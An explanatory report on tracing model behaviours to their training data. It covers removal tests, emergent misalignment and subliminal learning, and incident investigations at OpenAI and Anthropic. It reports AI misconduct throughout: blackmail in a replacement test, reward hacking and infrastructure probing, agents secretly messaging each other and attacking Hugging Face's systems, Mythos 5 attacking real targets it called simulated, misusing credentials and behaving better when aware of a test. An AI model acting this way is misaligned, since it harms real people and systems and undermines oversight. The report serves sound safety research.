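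## Testing whether the suspected data caused the behaviour

An attribution method always ranks some training examples highest, even if none of them affected the behaviour, so an auditor still has to check whether the top-ranked examples did. The most direct check is a removal test.

### How a removal test works

1. Score every training example for its likely contribution to the behaviour.
2. Remove the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 10%.
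3. Retrain from the checkpoint saved just before that training stage, with the same settings.
4. Retrain from the same checkpoint again, this time after removing an equal number of examples at random.
5. Compare the behaviour and the other abilities of the two retrained models.

Comparing against random removal is necessary because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are removed. In one trial from the July 2026 study *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used influence functions to choose which half of a fine-tuning set to remove, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 18.7% to 12.2%. Removing a random half lowered it to 13.9%, so using influence functions reduced the rate by only 1.7 percentage points more.

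The same study shows why step 5 includes other abilities. One filter seemed to stop a model from bringing up ethical theories such as utilitarianism, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant. Its scores on every other behaviour were also similar to those of the checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

Results also vary between training runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 models for each filter it tested, using different random starting values and data orders.

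If removing the suspected examples reduces the behaviour clearly more than removing random ones, and the model keeps its other abilities, the suspected examples contributed to the behaviour in that training run. The auditor still won't know why they had this effect, or whether they would have it in another model. A negative result is harder to interpret, because inaccurate scores may have led the auditor to remove the wrong examples, the remaining data may teach the same behaviour, or the model may have learned it at an earlier stage. The auditor can help rule out inaccurate scores by planting a known cause in the data and checking that the method finds it.

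### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The clearest success so far is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire noticed that preference training had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to help with harmful requests, but only if the user added an instruction about format. Before preference training, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words".

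To find the cause, Goodfire used activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads text. It collected 150 prompts on which the model had changed from refusing to complying. For each prompt, it ran the old and new responses through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. The mean of these differences is the "probe", which represents the change in behaviour. Goodfire then did the same subtraction for every preference pair:

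score = cos(b, d)

Here b is the probe, d is the activations for the preferred response minus those for the rejected one, and cos measures how closely b and d point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A pair with a high score should push the model towards the new behaviour. As a check, Goodfire added the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations as it responded. The model then complied with harmful requests more often, but only when the request included a format instruction.

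The highest-scoring pairs mostly contained crude or sexual writing requests with detailed instructions. In one, the preferred response described a real American football player in a humiliating scene, and the rejected response refused the request. None of the five examples Goodfire lists mentions business competitors, so an auditor who searched for text like the harmful message would probably have missed them.

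Goodfire then changed the data, repeated the preference training, and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests taken from real conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

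The swap worked, which suggests that many of the labels were reversed. GPT-4o had graded the responses, and the highest-graded one became the preferred response. GPT-4o may have given higher grades for following detailed instructions even when refusing would have been better.

Removing pairs by model was possible only because the dataset's makers had recorded which model wrote each response. The removal doesn't prove that only those four models caused the behaviour, since each of Goodfire's ranking methods gave a different set of four.

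Filtering left the model's scores in mathematics and instruction-following almost unchanged, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Once Goodfire had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as a judge. Those two methods did better than the probe at the smallest removal size, but the probe did best when 30,000 pairs were removed.

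### Predicting what preference data will teach

A removal test starts with an observed behaviour. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026), Goodfire instead examines the preference data before training to try to predict what a model will learn from it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. If hyperlinks are more common in the preferred responses to a certain kind of question, the model will probably learn to add hyperlinks when answering that kind of question.

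Researchers tested the method by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Olmo models. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes in behaviour closely matched the actual ones, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). R² was 0.58 for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from prompts in the dataset, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

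The search turned up several things that few developers would think to test:

- Some preferred responses complied with unsafe requests presented as fiction, and preference training did make the model easier to talk out of refusing.
- The model learned to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its scores on general flattery tests hardly changed.
- It added more web links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented.
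- It enthusiastically wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

To check the method against a known cause, the team rewrote responses to 5% of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on one set of tests. The team could find and greatly reduce this planted behaviour.

Some natural behaviours were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four narrow ones: the physics flattery, the invented links, the fan fiction, and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. All four fell on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant.

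The model still wrote fan fiction after the team filtered out the matching preference pairs. They then found many more similar examples in the data from the previous fine-tuning stage. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour at that stage, and that other preference pairs about fan fiction strengthened it. An auditor with only the preference data could have run a careful removal test and wrongly concluded that training examples weren't responsible.

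### When removing the data makes little difference

Rosser and Lee expected removal to work on ordinary chatbot habits as well. They started from the midtrained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' own set. To save money, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during fine-tuning:

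- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to China's government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Researchers in one study scored every training example with several methods, including influence functions, a probe and a language model judge. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained, and asked each new model 100 questions per behaviour. For most behaviours, removing the chosen examples worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such phrases any less. Even after the researchers deleted every bold marker from the training text, the model used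 bold as often as before.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples chosen by the probe or the judge clearly reduced it.

The scoring methods could find a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

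| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge was almost perfect here, so poor scoring probably wasn't the only reason it failed on chatbot habits. But risky financial advice is easy to recognise, and the judge might still miss examples that encourage a liberal lean in less obvious ways.

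Rosser and Lee next fine-tuned the checkpoint on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase. When they added the top-scoring refusal examples to the coding data, refusal came back, which is good evidence that those examples caused it.

They offer two possible explanations. The lesson may be spread too thinly across the data for any filter to isolate it, or the midtrained model may already have learned to imitate assistants with these habits, so that almost any fine-tuning on questions and answers makes them appear. They favour the second explanation for Olmo 3, whose midtraining data included material later used to build its fine-tuning set. Starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the single word "Okay" moved it closer to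 the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal. When they started from a checkpoint that had not been through midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better for the two behaviours they tried, especially validating feelings.

One reader called the title mildly misleading, and one of the authors agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader quickly tried to repeat the bold-text experiment and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. In this replication, the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication might be flawed, but it gives some reason to doubt the original result.

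The study also used a small sample and a form of training that takes less compute, so the results might differ in a full run. However, Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has met the same problem. Its paper *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that filtering fine-tuning data "frequently works surprisingly poorly" for safety-related traits. The three traits it examines in Gemini are negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test.

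These findings conflict with Goodfire's less than they seem. Goodfire's main success and Rosser and Lee's one exception both involve refusing harmful requests, and Goodfire also had little success with narrow habits such as the physics flattery. The two teams' results differ most on formatting. Goodfire brought bold text, emojis and tables back close to their earlier rates, most reliably by filtering out the relevant tokens or adjusting the reward. But it did this during preference training, whereas Rosser and Lee changed the data for the fine-tuning stage before it. An auditor can reasonably expect a removal test to work on refusal, but there is much less evidence that it will work on a model's tone, politics or habits of argument.

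### Behaviour that doesn't resemble the data

Two discoveries from 2025 limit what an auditor can find by searching for examples that look like the behaviour.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models on flawed code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the training prompts included an educational reason for the flawed code. Since nearly the same code can have a very different effect depending on the request, the lineage record needs to keep each request with its code.

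One explanation is that the model can already imitate a malicious character, and training on bad examples strengthens that character. Other researchers have found features associated with such a character and used them to raise or lower misalignment, though not to eliminate it.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of 44 mostly unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

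The five-point fall understates how much the advice contributed, because the examples were highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so removing a fifth left far more than the model needed to learn the behaviour. An auditor should therefore also try removing the whole dataset to measure its total contribution.

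The amount of other data also matters. In Rosser and Lee's trial, the judge missed 163 risky examples, but they were mixed with 5,837 harmless ones, and the retrained model gave no harmful answers.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score. The rankings also differed between models. On two of the three datasets, some models' rankings were negatively correlated with each other, while rankings from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor without access to the original model would learn much less from scores computed on a substitute.

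Subliminal learning is even harder to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student also became fonder of owls, although this training data contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain patterns that only a closely related model learns.

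Later experiments on what researchers call phantom transfer used ordinary text, and a preference such as one for Catholicism persisted even after the researchers removed every example that looked suspicious. One of them suspects that this happens because the trait is spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. A researcher on the data-filtering study thinks instead that the text may favour Catholicism very slightly throughout, and that an expert on the religion might notice.

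Either way, removing individual examples is unlikely to help. The auditor could instead remove everything a suspected teacher model generated, much as Goodfire removed pairs by model. To make this possible, the record must identify the model that generated each example and that model's base model.

### Did fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that was about to replace it. The model could read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post.

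In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic post from May, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for the behaviour. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They think the gap was largely responsible, and that Claude most likely got its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

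There is good evidence that a gap in the training data contributed to the Claude 4 models' behaviour in the blackmail test. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for these models consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the test has the model act by itself with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training tasks made models improve faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks.

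The evidence that fiction was the source is less direct. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character from its pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chat data. Misconduct fell significantly. A larger set of stories and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

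But the comparison model was trained without the extra documents. Training it on the same amount of fiction that didn't feature well-behaved AIs would have been closer to random removal. The team also only added text, so it did not test whether Claude would have blackmailed anyone if its pretraining data had contained no hostile AIs.

Part of the evidence against the other two explanations is that the improvements lasted through further RL, and even models without the extra documents became better behaved. However, the tasks in this experiment were chosen to target harmlessness. The result therefore makes it less likely that harmlessness training caused the blackmail, but provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other abilities did.

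A successful fix also doesn't show where a behaviour came from, because new training can override a habit regardless of its source. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. That doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because its training data had lacked those conversations. Stories about good AIs could likewise counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else.

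A fix may not remove the underlying problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test. But Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

Behaviour might also have different causes in other developers' models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, rather than RL. The researchers caution against applying this finding to other model families.

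To test the fiction explanation directly, a developer would have to pretrain two models, one with stories about hostile AIs and one without, and give both the same later training. Based on the cost of training Olmo 3 Think, pretraining alone would cost more than $2 million per model, and a frontier model would cost far more. A cheaper experiment would train one copy of a saved base checkpoint on hostile-AI stories and another on an equal amount of unrelated fiction, then compare their blackmail rates. If only the hostile-AI stories raised the rate, the developer would know that such stories can cause this behaviour, but not that they caused it in Claude Opus 4.

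## Investigating an incident inside the developer

A removal test requires a suspected cause, but when a model starts behaving oddly, its developer often has only the behaviour and a training history full of possible causes. The developer's staff can look for the cause by running old checkpoints, reading the RL rollouts and checking how each reward scored them, which outsiders usually can't do. In 2026, OpenAI used this access to trace the goblins in its models' output to a probable source. For the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it found worrying trends in training but reported no test of whether they were the cause. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of a serious fault in Claude Mythos 5 and did not find a single origin.

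### The order of work

1. Preserve the model, its transcripts and its training records before anyone changes or deletes them.
2. Define the behaviour precisely enough to count, and measure how often it occurs.
3. Test saved checkpoints to find the earliest one that shows it.
4. Divide the cases by product setting or task to see where they cluster.
5. Search the training data and rewards that could have affected those cases.
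6. Change the suspected cause, retrain from a checkpoint saved before it, and see whether the behaviour changes.
7. Find every later model that inherited the cause.

The retraining in step 6 costs far more than the rest, so it makes sense to narrow down the suspects first.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about working out why a model did something harmful, recommends that the developer keep at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system from the incident. Staff can then put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it acts differently. They can't restore live websites, so they may need another model to imitate the sites' responses.

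The previous version of the model is also worth keeping. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that the company went back to the older version within days. It later partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The rarer the behaviour, the more responses staff have to examine in step 2, especially if they want to tell whether it is becoming more common.

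They also need to check that they have described the behaviour correctly, because a harmful act can have an innocent explanation. The same post lists ten alarming behaviours that looked much less sinister once investigated. For example, testers planted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic in the search results Claude Opus 4.5 received, and the model made up other results. This looked like deception, but the model had treated the claims as an attempt to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore.

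Investigators can choose between explanations by working out what each predicts. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a program, but old errors elsewhere in the code blocked the save. In 13% of attempts, it broke its instructions by getting around the block without fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

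Staff can quickly find the earliest checkpoint that shows a behaviour if the behaviour persists once it has appeared. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes nine tests for 500 checkpoints. A behaviour that grows gradually has no clear starting point, so staff have to decide beforehand what level counts as its appearance.

Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during the RL training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training. If nobody had noticed until after the release, the same repair would have required repeating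 much more of the training.

The search in step 5 should include the training software as well as the data. Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which developers try to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Several software misconfigurations caused this, so nobody would have found it by reading the tasks. A list of known mistakes is another good place to look. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the mistakes in Anthropic's August risk report include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

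### The goblins

OpenAI's goblin investigation followed roughly this order, although it began with a different complaint. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check.

A program can count uses of the word "goblin", but measuring overfamiliarity would have required a grader and an agreed definition of the term. The 175% rise in "goblin" meant the word was 2.75 times as common as before, but OpenAI did not say how often the word appeared. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time. The habit became much more obvious a few months later, with GPT-5.4.

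OpenAI then divided the responses by personality setting and found that two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the little-used Nerdy setting. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 responses with 300 mentions, 250 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of the mentions, and the other 9,750 responses would contain 100. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had simply picked up a trend from the internet. The clustering suggested that training for the Nerdy personality was involved, but a full explanation also had to account for the remaining third of the mentions.

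Next, OpenAI compared rollouts that mentioned the creatures with rollouts on the same task that didn't. Using the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story is likely to produce both more goblins and more playful writing. Comparing stories with tax advice would have made a reward for playfulness look like a reward for goblins. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the rollouts with creatures in about three-quarters of the datasets. This shows how consistent the preference was but not how strong, because OpenAI did not publish the average difference in score.

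The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, so it did not directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI describes two ways the habit could have spread. RL may have changed the model's general style, so that a habit rewarded in one setting also appeared in others. Or staff may have reused rollouts containing goblins as fine-tuning data, which would have taught the habit again without the Nerdy instructions.

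If the cause were a general change in style, mentions outside the Nerdy setting would increase during the RL run itself, while reused rollouts could affect the model only in later training. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions happened during training, which favours a general change in style. But GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, so reused data probably contributed as well.

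OpenAI's search of that data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the models were overusing in the same way. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If OpenAI had deleted only the examples with goblins and gremlins, many others showing the same habit would have stayed in the data.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This confirms that the setting was producing many of the mentions, but it doesn't test the training explanation, because retiring a setting doesn't change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words. Making both changes at once was sensible if the aim was to stop the mentions, but if a later model didn't mention goblins, that wouldn't show which change had worked.

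The missing test would continue training twice from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training, once with the reward and once without it. In Goodfire's experiment with planted goblins, a small share of altered examples had a large effect, which makes it more plausible that a reward for one little-used personality could have had a large effect too.

The last step came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Even without a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and Codex users can restore the habit by turning the instruction off with a command OpenAI has published. A developer that reuses this model's responses as training data would have to search them for the same words, including any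 responses written without the instruction.

### Probing and unauthorised messages in OpenAI's training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced the much harder question of whether training had encouraged its models to cheat in this way. Its technical report on the incident describes a review of the models' actions, final answers and written reasoning in past RL runs. The review was part of a wider study of millions of rollouts.

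The review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was fairly mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable behavior, because developers often want a model to find shortcuts.

Some of the cheating was more serious. In one task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, it had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The model went beyond the tools it had been given, changed the time and was rewarded again.

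OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour infrastructure probing. It became more common during one of the runs that produced the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. It was especially likely when the intended tools or internet access didn't work. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't ensure every problem in such large runs is solvable in the intended way.

The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together through an official tool. If so, a model trained without the tool should show less of it, but OpenAI does not report such a comparison.

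These findings show that the behaviours existed before the July tests, and that training had not eliminated them and had sometimes reinforced them. Under Olmo 3's scoring method, for example, if one of eight attempts at a task succeeded by cheating and the other seven failed honestly, the cheat would get an advantage of 0.875 and each honest failure would get −0.125. OpenAI has not said whether it uses the same formula, but any method that favours high-scoring attempts would have a similar effect.

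The evidence doesn't establish that these rewards caused the increase. As a model becomes more capable, it may succeed at more kinds of probing even if it tries no more often. The mix of tasks may also have changed, or more tasks may have been broken later in the run. The review relied heavily on written reasoning, so the measured rate could also rise if the model became more explicit about what it was doing.

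The agents' opportunities to exchange messages also changed. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents to supply it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own, and the internal research model was trained during this period. Later agents therefore had more messages to find and answer, which could have increased the number of serious cases even if they weren't rewarded.

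OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents, so the training trends alone may not explain it. It might have happened even if the model's probing had not increased, and it might have been avoided if the tasks had been solvable.

OpenAI could test part of this with the records it already has. As in the goblin case, it could compare attempts at the same task with and without probing, and report how often the attempts with probing scored higher. So far it has published examples of rewarded probing but not this figure. It could then train two copies of a checkpoint from before the increase on the same tasks, giving one copy no reward for attempts that involved probing.

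An experiment by Anthropic makes OpenAI's explanation more believable. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then tested this model and eight of its ordinary models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The specially trained model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, and none of the others did. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour. But bad environments were concentrated in this model's training, and it belongs to a different model family from OpenAI's, so the experiment can't show how much rewarded cheating contributed to the July incident.

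OpenAI is now adding safety material to pretraining, filtering synthetic data more strictly, penalising misaligned behaviour throughout RL and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. These are reasonable responses to a serious incident, but because OpenAI is changing so many parts of its training at once, it will be hard to tell from the next model which of the old practices was responsible. METR and Redwood Research are separately assessing the models' behaviour.

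### Anthropic's search for the source of biased reasoning

In one incident Anthropic found in its archive, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task's history.

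Anthropic had the weights, the checkpoints, the RL rollouts and the people who had built the training tasks. It first wrote 12 simulated scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times on every model. A grader scored the results from 1 to 10, where 1 was best. Anthropic also used classifiers to search the RL rollouts for milder cases, in which the model's reasoning acknowledged a rule and then gave reasons not to follow it. Finally, it looked for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by saying its surroundings weren't real.

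| Model | Average score in the scenarios | Mild biased reasoning in RL, early to late | Acts excused as simulated, late in RL (certain computer tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | 4.1% to 2.1% | 0.081% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 3.4% to 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 2.7% to 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.5% to 2.5% | 0.022% |

If RL had been rewarding biased reasoning, it would probably have become more common during training. It became less common in Mythos 5 and stayed about the same in the two newest models. The training rates also don't explain the differences between models. Opus 5 made the "simulated" excuse more often than Mythos 5 late in training, but did far better in the scenarios. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases relate to the incident.

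A complete explanation of the biased-reasoning scores might also fail to explain why Mythos 5 was so unusually harmful. In a separate simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the next-worst model. But several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, with averages of roughly 4.5 to 5.9.

Anthropic did find one plausible contributor. In some computer tasks, a fault had made the intended solution unavailable, and Mythos 5 responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or using a colleague's credit card. It reasoned that none of it was real, which was true in those tasks. Anthropic suggests that because so much of a model's training takes place in simulations, the model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But such episodes made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL training, and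 the rate fell as training went on.

The most promising lead was a set of tasks that Anthropic had left out when training the released version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. Training for the first included early versions of tasks that were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Training for the second omitted these tasks, partly because staff worried that they made the model lazy, and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

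Anthropic now regards the omission as a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's misalignment. Since the two versions also differed in how they treated questions, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the missing tasks. A later experiment comes closer to isolating it. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through RL, which had an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2, and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint.

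This is good evidence that more alignment training would have reduced the problem, but it doesn't show where the problem came from. The score was already high at the shared checkpoint and fell in both branches, so the cause of the biased reasoning probably came before that checkpoint. Opus 5 also started RL with a fairly high score, about 4.4, which then fell. These results make pretraining and fine-tuning worth investigating, but the evidence Anthropic has published is mostly about RL.

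The incident in AISI's tests raised the same question. While attacking a software project, Mythos 5 had described the project's real maintainer as a simulated character. If it attacked because of that belief, it should have stopped when it learned that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI checked this by replaying the moment before the attack with up to 16 extra pieces of information in the model's notes. After about four, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

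The stated belief is therefore not enough to explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. They did not try to test this, and they say doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may partly explain the good results of Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentions that it might be in an alignment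 test.

The disagreement affects the search for a cause, since comparing a newer model's training with that of Mythos 5 won't show what went wrong if the newer model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiment with extra alignment tasks, because its scores also come from simulated scenarios.

### Why the goblins were easier to trace

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins with a word search, and they were common enough in ordinary use to count. They clustered in one personality setting, which had its own reward, and OpenAI could compare each rollout that mentioned a goblin with others on the same task. Infrastructure probing and biased reasoning take many forms, so finding them depends on another model's judgement. Both also appeared across many tasks, and no single reward was an obvious cause.

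The difference was that OpenAI had found a particular reward that favoured the words it was trying to explain, while Anthropic was testing a remedy. OpenAI did not run a decisive experiment on the goblins, and Anthropic's comparison of two branches from one checkpoint was more rigorous than anything OpenAI reported in that case.

A search can also find a goblin in the training data. But if Mythos 5 behaved badly partly because it had too few tasks that taught it to stop, no search of its training data would turn up the missing ones. Anthropic could identify them because it had trained a version that included them and still knew why it had released the version without them.

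## Giving outside investigators access

When OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models, they chose what to look for and what to publish. Outsiders have had access to much less information. The most complete published test of outside access took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they did during a total of six days in OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because their data was incomplete.

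The two sides agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs.

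Because the investigation excluded training, Wijk and colleagues could not follow up an obvious lead. The agents had taken on work that other agents requested through an unauthorised message board. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they complied. OpenAI's own review of its training discusses the point, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

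They did establish that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

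The team's evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, a copy of the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The team couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team therefore couldn't test its explanations by replaying the incident with changes.

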